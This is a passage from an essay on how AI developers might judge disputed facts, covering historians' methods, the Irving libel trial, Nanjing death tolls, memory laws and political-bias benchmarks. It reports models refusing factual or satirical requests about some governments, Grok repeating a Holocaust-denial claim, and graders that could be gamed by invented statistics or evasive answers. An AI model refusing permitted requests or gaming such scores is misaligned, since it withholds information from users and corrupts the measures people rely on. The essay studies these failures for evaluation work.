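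Askell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so they prefer that Claude help users weigh the evidence themselves. When the model gives reasons for an answer, such as the registration figures behind a death toll, users can disagree with the developer's conclusion, although the developer can also choose which reasons the model presents.

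Disclosure helps to some extent. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" instruction within days and argue about it. In its Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those it makes to comply with local laws. But prompts are only a small part of what shapes a model, and no company publishes all the examples and grades it trains on.

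A developer that claims to follow the evidence gives critics a standard to hold it to. When Musk called Grok's answer on political violence false, anyone could look up the counts of attacks and see whether he was right. Outsiders can also check whether a model gives sceptics and believers the same assessment, and whether claims it calls 90% likely turn out true about nine times in ten. But if a company promises only to repeat the official position and a critic shows that the position is false, the company can still truthfully say that its model is working as intended.

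These checks don't stop a determined owner, and they need evidence the owner doesn't control. Attack counts and death registrations are publicly available, but the main records of events decades ago may be in the archives of the government whose account is in question.

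## How historians establish facts, and laws that fix the answer

Historians can't rerun the events they study, and many of their records come from people who had reasons to mislead. A trainer could use historians' methods for judging such records as another standard for disputed facts. Many countries also punish people for making particular statements about the past. Some of these laws protect well-established facts, while others mainly protect a nation's reputation.

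### Sources, corroboration and contrary evidence

Historians first ask who made a record, when, why, and how it reached them (its provenance). For centuries popes supported their claims to political power with the Donation of Constantine, a document in which a fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it contained words nobody used in Constantine's time.

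An authentic record can still be false, so historians also consider why it was made. The French historian Marc Bloch valued evidence that its makers never intended for historians. Unlike a general writing a memoir, a clerk who files an invoice for coffins is usually trying to get the bill paid rather than to convince readers.

Historians then look for corroboration from independent sources. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report a killing that happened as one that didn't. Four such witnesses who never spoke to one another multiply the odds that it happened by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If three of them are only repeating what the first told them, the four reports multiply the odds by only 3.

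Historians also have to deal with evidence against their own view. In a law review note on historians as expert witnesses, Jonathan Martin warned that a historian who fails to do this becomes an advocate instead of an adviser, and that courtrooms encourage this change.

It also helps to separate claims about an event from interpretations and moral judgements of it. Allied bombers killed about 25,000 people in Dresden in February 1945. That is a claim about an event, and records can confirm or refute it. Whether the raid shortened the war is a matter of interpretation, and the evidence rules out some answers but may leave several. Whether the raid was wrong is a moral question, which the evidence informs but can't settle. Some words, such as "genocide", combine a claim about events with a judgement about how to classify them.

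### Objectivity and neutrality

Even historians who try to keep themselves out of their work have to choose which facts to collect. In 1824 the German historian Leopold von Ranke set out to show the past as it really was, and many of his successors took this to mean that historians should keep themselves out of their work. Maza, in *Facts or Fictions*, quotes the American historian Edward Cheyney, who in 1901 wanted colleagues to collect facts and "arrange them as the facts themselves demanded".

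Peter Novick's *That Noble Dream* (1988) traced this ideal through the American historical profession. In Novick's account, the ideal held that the past is real, that facts exist before anyone interprets them, and that a historian can be as disinterested as a good judge. Confidence in it fell during the First World War, when historians who had promised detachment wrote propaganda for their governments. In the 1930s Carl Becker and Charles Beard argued that historians' own times and interests shape what they write. Confidence recovered during the early Cold War, then broke down again from the 1960s. Novick concluded that readers learn nothing useful about a work of history when someone calls it objective. The book soon became standard reading for graduate students, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Some Muddled Thoughts on Truth, Non-Fiction, History, and Objectivity*.

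Haskell (1990), in *Objectivity is not Neutrality*, replied that Novick had confused objectivity with neutrality. Objective historians can have strong commitments, but they need enough detachment to set their own view aside for a while, state a rival's case as the rival would, and then answer it. They can then firmly take a side. Haskell thought Novick's own book was a good example of this because it was fair to people Novick disagreed with.

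By Haskell's standard, a model should be able to state Holocaust deniers' arguments accurately and then explain why they fail. The US Energy Department's clause against favouring any viewpoint, read literally, would forbid that explanation.

Postmodern critics such as Keith Jenkins went further than Novick, arguing that historians never have access to the past itself, only to constructed accounts of it. The historian Richard Evans replied, as Stack (2025) recounts in *Objectivity and the historian*, that painters sitting around a mountain will produce different pictures of it, but one who paints a fried egg has gone wrong. This refutes the claim that all accounts are equally good, but it doesn't help much when two painters disagree about how steep the slope is. For such disagreements, Stack relies on the profession as a whole. No historian is free of bias, but historians with different backgrounds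 who test one another's evidence can get closer to the truth than any of them would alone.

### Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt

In a libel trial in 2000, a London court applied these ideas to the work of David Irving, a British author of about thirty books. Irving claimed that Hitler had known nothing of the extermination of the Jews until at least October 1943. From 1988 he also denied that the Nazis had killed people in gas chambers at Auschwitz. In *Denying the Holocaust*, the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called him a Holocaust denier who bent evidence to fit his politics. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin Books.

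English law presumed that the damaging words were untrue, so the defendants had to prove them substantially true. This meant showing that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence. The judge, Charles Gray, sat without a jury and wrote in *Trial Judgement* that establishing what happened under the Nazis was "a task for historians", and that the court had to decide only how Irving had treated the evidence. Gray applied the usual civil standard, that a claim must be more likely true than not, but wanted stronger evidence because the accusation was so serious.

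In practice the two questions overlapped, because Gray couldn't decide whether Irving had misrepresented the evidence about Auschwitz without weighing that evidence. Still, in *Objective historian standard applied to determine libel in Irving v. Penguin Books*, Schneider thought "historical methodology on trial" described the case better than "history on trial", the phrase the newspapers liked.

The defence hired Richard Evans to examine Irving's work. Evans (2003), in *The Holocaust in Court*, described spending about 18 months on it with two doctoral students. They first checked Irving's books and speeches for Holocaust denial, then examined what Irving considered his best evidence, a chain of documents that supposedly showed Hitler protecting Jews. For each document, they looked up Irving's footnote, found the original in an archive or in the files that the court had made Irving hand over,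 and compared it with what he had published. They did the same with his book on Dresden to see whether he distorted evidence only when writing about Hitler.

One of the documents was a note by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, about a telephone call to his deputy Reinhard Heydrich at 1.30 pm on 30 November 1941. It reads "Judentransport aus Berlin. Keine Liquidierung", or "Transport of Jews from Berlin. No liquidation". In *Hitler's War* (1977), Irving presented the note as "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general. He wrote that Hitler had summoned Himmler and obliged him to make the call.

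The note supports none of this. "Transport" is singular and the note specifies Berlin, so it concerned one trainload of people. The note doesn't mention Hitler. Himmler did telephone from Hitler's headquarters, but his appointment diary, which turned up in a Moscow archive in the 1990s, indicates that the two men met only afterwards. The order didn't save the people on the train, who were shot when they reached Riga that day.

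Irving told the court that he had misread the word as a plural. But in a 1974 letter, three years before the book appeared, he had copied it correctly in the singular. He accepted from the mid-1980s that the note referred to one train, yet the 1991 edition repeated the error. In May 1998 he conceded on his website that his theory about Hitler's order was wrong, but that August he posted a document asserting it again.

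The Dresden check turned up a forged police report that put the dead at 202,040 and expected the total to reach 250,000. Irving printed it in his book even though he had only a copy of a copy, had once called the report spurious himself, and had heard from a Dresden archivist that it was a forgery. The genuine report gave about a tenth as many deaths, because someone in the Nazi propaganda ministry had added a zero to each figure. Evans pointed out that the forged total was implausible from the start, because it implied that at least a third of Dresden's 600,000 people had died. A 1943 raid that destroyed half of Hamburg's buildings had killed about 3.3% of that city's population.

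### Careless or dishonest?

Evans argued that a careless historian's mistakes would point in all directions, whereas Irving's all helped Hitler's reputation or made the Allies look worse. If each of 15 innocent mistakes were equally likely to help or harm Hitler's reputation, the chance of all 15 helping it would be 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

That calculation overstates the strength of the argument. The defendants chose which 19 episodes to present, and they had no reason to include mistakes that made Hitler look worse. A sincere admirer might also misread documents in Hitler's favour without noticing. Gray partly addressed the selection problem by observing that he had seen no mistake of Irving's that harmed Hitler's reputation.

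On the second question, Gray relied on other evidence. Irving dismissed inconvenient documents as forgeries but accepted the Dresden report. He doubted camp survivors but trusted Hitler's adjutants. He explained one omission by saying that the material "would bore the pants off an audience". Under questioning he gave up major claims, then reasserted some of them. Gray concluded that most of the falsification was deliberate. Irving failed to get permission to appeal.

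Gray compared Irving with a "conscientious historian". The judgment doesn't define this in one place, but its findings imply several duties:

- Tell readers when you are speculating.
- Don't accept the part of a witness's account that suits you and ignore the rest without a good reason.
- Don't shorten a quotation in a way that changes the impression it gives.
- Find out where a suspicious document came from before using it.
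- Read a document in the light of what else was happening at the time.
- Apply the same standard to all the evidence.

Gray held the defence to this standard too. He rejected its claim that Irving had suppressed a letter about Hitler's reaction to the Riga shootings, partly because the story was at least third-hand. He also found Evans's general verdict on Irving too sweeping, since Irving's military history had much to commend it.

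Gray's findings on Auschwitz show why historians consider pieces of evidence together. He accepted many of Irving's criticisms of individual items. Few building documents clearly refer to gassing, some witnesses exaggerated, and the camp did need the cyanide pesticide Zyklon B to kill lice. But fumigation could not explain why builders redesigned a crematorium in 1942 so that living people could walk down into it, or why the camp urgently ordered a gas-tight door with a spy-hole. Prisoners and SS men also gave similar accounts that fitted the documents, and Gray found no sign that they had copied one another.

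### Revision and denial

Historians revise each other's work all the time. Two of the defence's witnesses, Christopher Browning and Peter Longerich, disagreed about when the Nazi leadership decided to kill all of Europe's Jews. Browning placed the decision in September or October 1941 and Longerich in April 1942. Evans considered this a legitimate disagreement because neither was trying to falsify the documents.

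A historian can greatly revise the death toll at a camp without denying the Holocaust. Soviet investigators claimed in 1945 that four million people had died at Auschwitz, and the memorial there displayed that figure for decades. Around 1990 Franciszek Piper, a historian at the Auschwitz museum, reduced it to about 1.1 million, mainly by adding up records of deportations to the camp. Many Western historians had never accepted the Soviet number, and the estimate of about six million Jewish deaths didn't depend on it, so the revision doesn't support deniers who cite it as proof that the Holocaust's death toll was invented.

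Piper changed the official figure because of evidence that others could check, while Irving kept using the forged Dresden figures after learning why they were suspect. A trainer can't tell the two apart by how far each departed from an official figure, because Piper departed further from his than many deniers on other subjects do from theirs.

### How many people died in Nanjing?

Japanese troops captured Nanjing, then China's capital, on 13 December 1937, and over the following weeks they killed huge numbers of prisoners of war and civilians. The evidence comes from people with very different interests. John Rabe, a German businessman who ran a safety zone for refugees, recorded killings in his diary, although he belonged to the Nazi Party and Germany was on good terms with Japan. The American missionary John Magee filmed victims in hospital. Japanese soldiers described executions in their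 own diaries. In the 1980s a Japanese army veterans' association collected testimony hoping to disprove the massacre, but received so many accounts of killings that its magazine published an apology to the Chinese people.

The number of dead is much less certain:

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing tribunal (1947) and the Chinese government | Over 300,000 | Mass killings and scattered killings in and around Nanjing |
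| Tokyo tribunal (1948), main findings | Over 200,000 | Civilians and prisoners, city and vicinity, first six weeks |
| Tokyo tribunal, verdict on General Matsui | Over 100,000 | Six or seven weeks |
| Kasahara Tokushi, historian | 100,000 to nearly 200,000, perhaps more | City and six surrounding counties, early December to late March |
| Hata Ikuhiko, historian | About 40,000 | City and outskirts, about six weeks |
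| Rabe (1938) | 50,000–60,000 | Civilians only |

Part of the disagreement is about which area to count. In 1938 Lewis Smythe, an American sociologist at a university in the city, organised a sample survey of war damage. From the survey, it was estimated that soldiers' violence had killed about 2,400 civilians in the city, with another 4,200 taken away, and that violence had killed nearly 27,000 people in the surrounding countryside. Including the countryside brings the number killed to about twelve times the city's 2,400. The survey probably undercounted, since nobody could interview a family that had died or fled, and it did not count soldiers' deaths.

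The choice of period matters because killings continued in the countryside after the worst weeks in the city. Historians must also decide which soldiers to count. Most include prisoners whom the Japanese army executed, but some Japanese writers leave out captured men who had thrown away their uniforms, on the disputed ground that executing them was lawful.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. The Tokyo tribunal supported its figure with records of about 155,000 burials. About 43,000 of these came from the Red Swastika Society, a charity whose work foreigners in the city described at the time. The other 112,000 came from a second charity, the Chongshantang, whose totals appeared only after the war. Some historians doubt that a small organisation could have buried more than 100,000 bodies, most of them in a single month, while others defend the record. Burial totals also include soldiers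 who died fighting, and leave out bodies that the Yangtze carried away.

The massacre certainly happened, but plausible estimates of the death toll differ several-fold. The evidence doesn't establish a toll of 300,000, although a broad enough definition of the massacre may allow a figure of that size. If an answer key listed only "300,000", a model that gave Kasahara's range would be marked wrong, just like one that denied the massacre. People in China have faced a similar problem. In December 2021 a Shanghai college dismissed a lecturer, Song Gengyi, after a recording showed her telling students that the official figure lacked statistical support.

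### Laws about the past

Memory laws prescribe or forbid statements about the past. China's measures against "historical nihilism" are one example, and Europe has several of its own:

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum prison term for the basic offence |
|---|---|---|
| France, Gayssot Act (1990) | Contesting Nazi crimes against humanity, as the Nuremberg tribunal's charter defines them | 1 year |
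| Switzerland, Article 261bis | Denying or grossly minimising genocide for discriminatory reasons | 3 years |
| Poland, 2018 amendment | Blaming the Polish nation or state for Nazi crimes, "contrary to the facts" | 3 years, until parliament removed the penalty |
| Russia, Article 354.1 (2014) | Denying facts that the Nuremberg judgment established, or knowingly spreading falsehoods about Soviet conduct in the war | 3 years when introduced |
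| Turkey, Article 301 (2005) | Insulting "Turkishness", later changed to the Turkish nation | 3 years, later 2 |

In 2007 courts in two of these countries punished opposite statements about the mass killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire in 1915. A Swiss court convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". A Turkish court convicted two newspaper editors for publishing an interview that called the killings genocide.

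Perinçek appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled by ten votes to seven in 2015 that Switzerland had violated his freedom of expression. He accepted that there had been massacres and deportations but denied that they were legally genocide, and the judges did not decide whether he was right. They found that his statements did not amount to a call for hatred, and that nothing in Switzerland's history or current tensions justified a criminal penalty. They treated Holocaust denial differently because, in countries that had experienced Nazi crimes, it could amount to incitement even when presented as research.

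Poland's law reasonably targeted the phrase "Polish death camps", since Germans built and ran those camps in occupied Poland. But some Poles did kill Jews. In the town of Jedwabne in 1941, Polish residents murdered at least 340 of their Jewish neighbours, according to Poland's own state investigators. The law exempted scholars and artists, but whether a journalist could safely write about such killings would have depended on what a prosecutor considered "the facts". Parliament dropped the criminal penalty in June 2018, after protests from Israel and the United States.

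A court in Perm, Russia, fined a mechanic, Vladimir Luzgin, 200,000 roubles in 2016 for reposting an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in September 1939. The article was imprecise about the date, because Soviet troops crossed the border on 17 September, more than two weeks after the Germans. But they did invade, under a secret agreement with Germany to divide the country. The court checked the article against the Nuremberg judgment, which was a poor standard for this question because the tribunal tried Germans and one of its judges was Soviet.

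### The argument over memory laws

The best case for such laws concerns Holocaust denial. Deniers have to explain why so much evidence contradicts them, and Evans noted that they usually claim the Allies and Jews manufactured it. Denial therefore accuses survivors and their families of fraud. A government can reasonably see this as an attack on living people, especially in a country whose officials helped deport them. Defenders add that such laws follow historians' findings instead of competing with them, and that honest researchers have no need to deny the gas chambers.

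In December 2005, nineteen French historians and writers signed an appeal called *Liberté pour l'histoire* ("Freedom for history"). They argued that in a free country neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth. They asked parliament to repeal parts of four laws: the Gayssot Act; a January 2001 law recognising the Armenian genocide; a May 2001 law declaring slavery a crime against humanity; and a February 2005 law requiring schools to teach the "positive role" of French colonial rule.

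One signatory was Pierre Vidal-Naquet, whose parents had died at Auschwitz and who had written a well-known book against Holocaust deniers. A lawsuit against Olivier Pétré-Grenouilleau, a historian of the slave trade, had prompted the appeal. He had said in an interview that the trade was not genocide, because slave traders wanted to keep their captives alive to sell. In 2006 the plaintiffs withdrew the case and the government removed the clause on colonial rule.

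The signatories were right that one memory law can encourage others with weaker foundations, and the 2005 law is good evidence of this. But that doesn't mean France should treat all four laws alike. The Gayssot Act covers crimes that courts examined in detail, whereas the 2005 law's colonial clause required teachers to adopt a value judgement. French constitutional judges have made a similar distinction. In 2012 they struck down a law against denying genocides that parliament had recognised, and in 2016 they upheld the Gayssot Act.

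Irving's case shows that a Holocaust denier can be refuted in court without a memory law. Britain has no law against Holocaust denial, and the London trial produced a public record of where he had misused documents. In 2006 an Austrian court sent him to prison for two speeches he had given in Austria in 1989, but he pleaded guilty, so nobody had to go through the evidence. Lipstadt opposed the sentence. The London case, however, depended on a defence that could afford years of expert work, and few people insulted by a denier could afford that.

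### When the law agrees with the evidence

The Gayssot Act and the evidence support the same answer about Auschwitz, but only the evidence makes that answer reasonable to believe. If France repealed the act, the building plans, witness accounts and deportation records would be unchanged. A trainer who cites the law as the reason for an answer cannot explain why the French law should be followed and the Turkish one should not.

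Punishing dissent also makes agreement less informative, as it did among Soviet biologists under Lysenko. This matters little for the Holocaust, because historians in Britain and the United States reach the same conclusions without such a law. It matters more for claims about Soviet conduct in the war, because much of the material is in Russian archives and Russian historians take a legal risk by publishing what they find there.

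A new kind of case for the courts arose in November 2025, when Grok generated a reply in French to a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. The reply contained the claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus and not for mass killing. The post drew more than a million views. Two French human rights groups announced complaints, and Paris prosecutors added Grok's statements to an investigation of X that they had opened that July. A later reply from Grok called the answer an error.

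In February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office as part of the investigation, which by then also covered sexualised images of women and children made by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May prosecutors handed the wider case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported. In France, formal investigation comes before any decision on a trial.

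The courts must decide whether Grok's answer broke French law, but an xAI engineer could have checked whether it was true from evidence that was already public. Grok had repeated an argument that Irving made in London, where Gray rejected it because of the spy-hole, the redesigned entrance and the witnesses. Irving had taken much of his case from Fred Leuchter, who found little cyanide in samples from the chamber walls. Leuchter wrongly assumed that killing people takes more cyanide than killing lice. It takes about one twenty-second as much.

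### What a trainer could borrow

Some of Gray's duties would make good tests for a model. A trainer could give it Himmler's note, ask what the note shows about Hitler, and mark the answer down if it omits the words "from Berlin" or adds an order from Hitler. To test even-handedness, the trainer could show the model two equally doubtful documents, one favourable to a government and one damaging to it, and check whether the model is as sceptical of one as of the other. Evans's argument about the direction of mistakes also applies to models. If a model makes 15 factual errors about a war and 14 of them favour the same country, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The trainer would have to draw the questions at random to avoid the selection problem in Irving's case.

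The answer key could have separate entries for different kinds of claim. For Nanjing, it would mark the massacre as certain and accept a range of death tolls, as long as the model stated which area, period and victims its figure covered. It would accept several interpretations of whether discipline in the Japanese army collapsed and, if so, why. It would have no correct answer for how present-day Japan should atone.

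Much of the historian's work is harder to score. Irving's books had many detailed footnotes to real documents, so a grader who counted citations would have given them excellent marks. Exposing them took experts who could read old German handwriting, and the case's findings concern only one author. Omissions are especially hard to grade, because the grader has to know what a fair account would have included, and two good historians may disagree about that. A grader comparing Browning's date with Longerich's should probably accept both, but would need to know the field to realise it.

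The evidence can also change. Before Himmler's appointment diary surfaced in Moscow, nobody could check when he had met Hitler on 30 November 1941. A careful historian writing in 1977 could have said that the note didn't mention Hitler, but not that the call came before their meeting. An answer key written then would have had to leave that question open, and someone would have needed to update it twenty years later.

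## Reporting each position, or declining to answer

A trainer who doesn't want to decide which side is right can teach a model to report what each side claims or to decline to answer. Attribution means saying who makes a claim without asserting or denying it. For example, "India's health ministry puts the Covid toll at 480,000" is true if that is the ministry's figure, even if the actual toll is different.

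This makes attribution easy to grade. The grader needs only the ministry's press release, and a ministry official and a WHO statistician would mark the sentence the same way. Attributed claims also stay true after the source changes its position, as the WHO has since it denied in March 2020 that the virus was airborne.

A model that reports each position still has to choose whom to quote, in what order and at what length. People who ask how many died want a number, so they will draw a conclusion from the answer even if the model avoids stating one.

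### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked with attribution for more than twenty years, under rules that include these:

- Verifiability: editors may add a claim only if a reliable source has already published it. Being sure that it's true is not enough.
- Neutral point of view: articles must fairly represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published.
- Due weight: each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, whatever editors or the public believe. Views held by a tiny minority usually get none, except in articles about those views.

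Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should state uncontested facts directly, in "Wikipedia's voice", and attribute claims when reliable sources seriously conflict. Writing "NASA believes the Earth is round" suggests that some sensible people disagree. Under the policy, editors should not present Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust and David Irving's denial of it as equally credible views, because readers would think historians were divided even if each attribution were accurate.

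Someone therefore has to judge which sources are reliable and which disputes are serious. In practice, this is close to the expert-consensus standard and has the same weakness when the sources judged reliable are wrong.

### The article on Gaza

In December 2023 an editor created an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". After a long discussion, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide" in May 2024. By late 2025 its first sentence stated without attribution that Israel was intentionally and systematically destroying the Palestinian people in Gaza.

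On 2 November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales objected on the article's discussion page that the introduction presented a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's voice. He asked editors to separate conduct and casualties from "legal characterization". An administrator had locked the page days earlier, though some news outlets blamed Wales for the lock.

One editor replied that the wording resulted from dozens of hours of debate. Another asked why articles should give partisan governments as much weight as UN bodies and human rights scholars. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands," since governments, analysts and campaign groups were all debating the question.

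The editors had the better argument about governments. Israel would deny committing genocide whether or not it had, and some of its enemies would allege it either way, so counting the governments on each side reveals little about what happened. Due weight also depends on reliable sources, and a government is not a reliable source on whether it committed a crime. A UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars have concluded that Israel committed genocide, and more specialists have come to agree, though some still dispute it.

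Wales had a stronger case about the legal claim. Genocide requires a particular intent, and much of the scholarly disagreement is about that intent. South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice will probably last until at least 2029. Someone who read only the first sentence couldn't tell which definition of genocide it used or that the court had not ruled. The introduction went on to list the bodies that had concluded it was genocide, but in November 2026 the first sentence still didn't attribute the claim to anyone.

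A model could state directly that Israel's campaign has killed tens of thousands of people, attribute the finding of genocide to those who made it, describe how specialists disagree, and add that the case is pending. Models may also pick up whichever wording Wikipedia's editors choose, since chatbots get much of their information from the site, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). A model that learns the page's first sentence may not learn about the argument over it.

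### Four answers to one question

Here are four ways to answer someone who asks how many people Covid-19 killed in India in 2020 and 2021:

| Approach | Answer | What a reader would probably believe |
|---|---|---|
| Official claim | "About 480,000." | About 480,000 people died and nobody disputes it |
| Flat contradiction | "The official figure is false. More than four million died." | Millions died, the exact scale is settled, and the government invented its figure |
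| Equal balance | "The government says 480,000 and the WHO says 4.7 million. The toll is disputed." | Either figure is about as likely as the other |
| Weighted attribution | "India confirmed about 480,000 deaths but missed many. Its own registration data suggest 3.3 to 4.3 million more deaths than normal, and the WHO estimated 4.7 million. Some of those people died of other causes, but the toll was probably several times the official count." | Probably millions died, the official count is narrower, and the exact number is uncertain |

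The last column is predicted rather than measured, although the experiment with the CDC's wording on autism showed that readers draw conclusions from what a text implies.

The balanced answer contains no false statement, but a reader who thinks the two figures equally likely would expect about 2.6 million deaths, a number neither source supports. The flat contradiction is closer to the likely toll but is unfair to the ministry, whose figure may be an accurate count of confirmed deaths.

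Weighted attribution gives the reader the most accurate picture, but the trainer must weigh the evidence first. The registration data justify the words "missed many" and "probably several times". If the trainer has no standard of truth beyond attribution, the trainer has to remove those words, and the answer again gives each position equal weight.

### False balance, implication and vagueness

False balance means presenting views as equally well supported when they are not, and it can occur even when every quotation is accurate. Suppose 97% of specialists accept a claim, and an answer quotes one who accepts it and one who rejects it. Two specialists chosen at random would disagree 50% of the time if the field were evenly divided, but only 5.8% of the time in this field (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). A reader who assumes the two were chosen at random should therefore multiply the odds of an even split,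 compared with a 97–3 split, by about 8.6.

Selective reporting can mislead in the same way. In an old story, a ship's captain writes in the log, "The mate was sober today." The entry is true, but readers assume the captain had a reason to mention it and conclude that the mate is usually drunk. A model that reports the Indian ministry's objections to the WHO's estimate but leaves out the government's own registration data can mislead without stating anything false. Doing so to protect the official figure is dishonest.

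Vague answers are harder to judge. "Experts disagree" is a good answer when they do and the model can't tell who is right. It becomes dishonest when the model has a fairly confident view, the user wants to know it, and the model uses vague words to hide it. One check is whether the model would have answered differently if the evidence had pointed the other way. If it would call India's toll "disputed" whether the registers showed three million extra deaths or none, the user can't learn anything about the toll from its answer.

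An open refusal can be more honest than a vague answer. A model that declines to say whether abortion should be legal, and explains that it doesn't give opinions on such questions, hides no facts. Refusing a factual question is worse, because users may conclude that nobody knows the answer. For example, America.gov's chatbot declined to say who won the 2020 election, and Chinese models declined questions about their country's politics.

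### How developers measure even-handedness

OpenAI published a test of political bias, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025, and Anthropic published one, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, in November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with five political slants on each of 100 topics | 1,350 pairs from opposing sides, on 150 topics |
| What the grader looks for | Dismissing the user's politics, inflaming them, giving personal opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equally good help for both sides, acknowledgement of opposing views, refusals |
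| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Separate score for factual accuracy | No | No |

On OpenAI's scale of political bias, which runs from 0 (least biased) to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and up to 0.107 respectively, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI left out answers that use web search, where a model has to choose between sources.

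Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the Claude models had a system prompt asking for even-handedness while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Using a Claude model as the grader seems to have mattered less. That grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs of answers, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so automated graders can evidently mistake evasion for balance.

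Neither test properly separates disputed values from disputed facts, though OpenAI's comes closer. Under its definitions, factual disagreement doesn't count as dismissing a user's view, and one-sided coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and the same score covers both questions a survey could investigate, such as "Are young moms happy?", and questions whose answers depend on what one thinks of abortion or immigration.

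Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. But Anthropic's even-handedness score compares how deeply the model engages with each side and how strong the evidence it gives for each side is. A model could score well by inventing one persuasive statistic for each party. An accurate model could also score badly on a topic where only one side has good evidence.

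Both companies have since replaced the tested models. Timoneda's 2026 audit avoided the problem by testing vaccines and abortion separately and scoring only the vaccine answers against a scientific consensus. It found that Grok's account of vaccine safety varied with the user.

### Scoring how models handle conflicting evidence

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among the documents behind it. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each claim against each document, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims that are conflicted. The second averages this ratio over all claims:

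contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both. The claim "Everyone should get vaccinated" is conflicted if one document recommends vaccination for all and another warns people with severe allergies against it. Adding an exception for those people removes the conflict, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

The researchers gave three models web passages that disagreed and had each write 100 short reports. When the models had no instructions about disagreement, 51–54% of their claims were conflicted. Asking them to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered that share by less than two percentage points. Detailed rules, including one to attribute information, did no better overall and raised Qwen3-32B's share from 54% to 56%.

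That result may reflect a flaw in the scoring rather than in attribution. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model splits a sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two one-sided claims. A report that reads as balanced might therefore still get a poor score.

ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable. If nine large studies support "vaccines do not cause autism" and one blog contradicts it, the metric counts the claim as conflicted, and a model could improve its score by adding that some people disagree. Training on this score alone would reward false balance.

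Disagreement between sources may work better as a warning to reconsider an answer. On *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark that tests for common misconceptions, the researchers told models about conflicts in their sources and had them answer again. Where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. But a model in the same experiment gave up a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore, where it is illegal to import or sell but legal to chew, because several authoritative-looking pages stated otherwise.

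### Willingness to criticise governments

Models can also refuse requests about some countries more often than similar requests about others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. In March 2026 the Board's researchers requested protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the others.

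| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Four of the five restrictive countries had the highest refusal rates, and the other ranked sixth, just below Taiwan, a permissive place. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten places restrictive, only two fit the ranking at least this well. But the countries differ in more than their laws. Protest is more dangerous in some of them, and models refused flyers more often than limericks, so concern for protesters' safety may account for part of the gap.

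Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places, which is odd because Taiwan has strong protections for speech. The published table for Taiwan also lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the accompanying text, that model refused nothing. The averages match the text if six rows are mislabeled, in which case the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2.

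The study measures whether a model will write what it is asked to, not whether the text is accurate. A model that refuses to mock a king has made no false claim about him, and one that fills a flyer with invented crimes counts as complying. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) distinguished such refusals from the US Federal Trade Commission's concern that companies may secretly train models to distort answers to factual questions.

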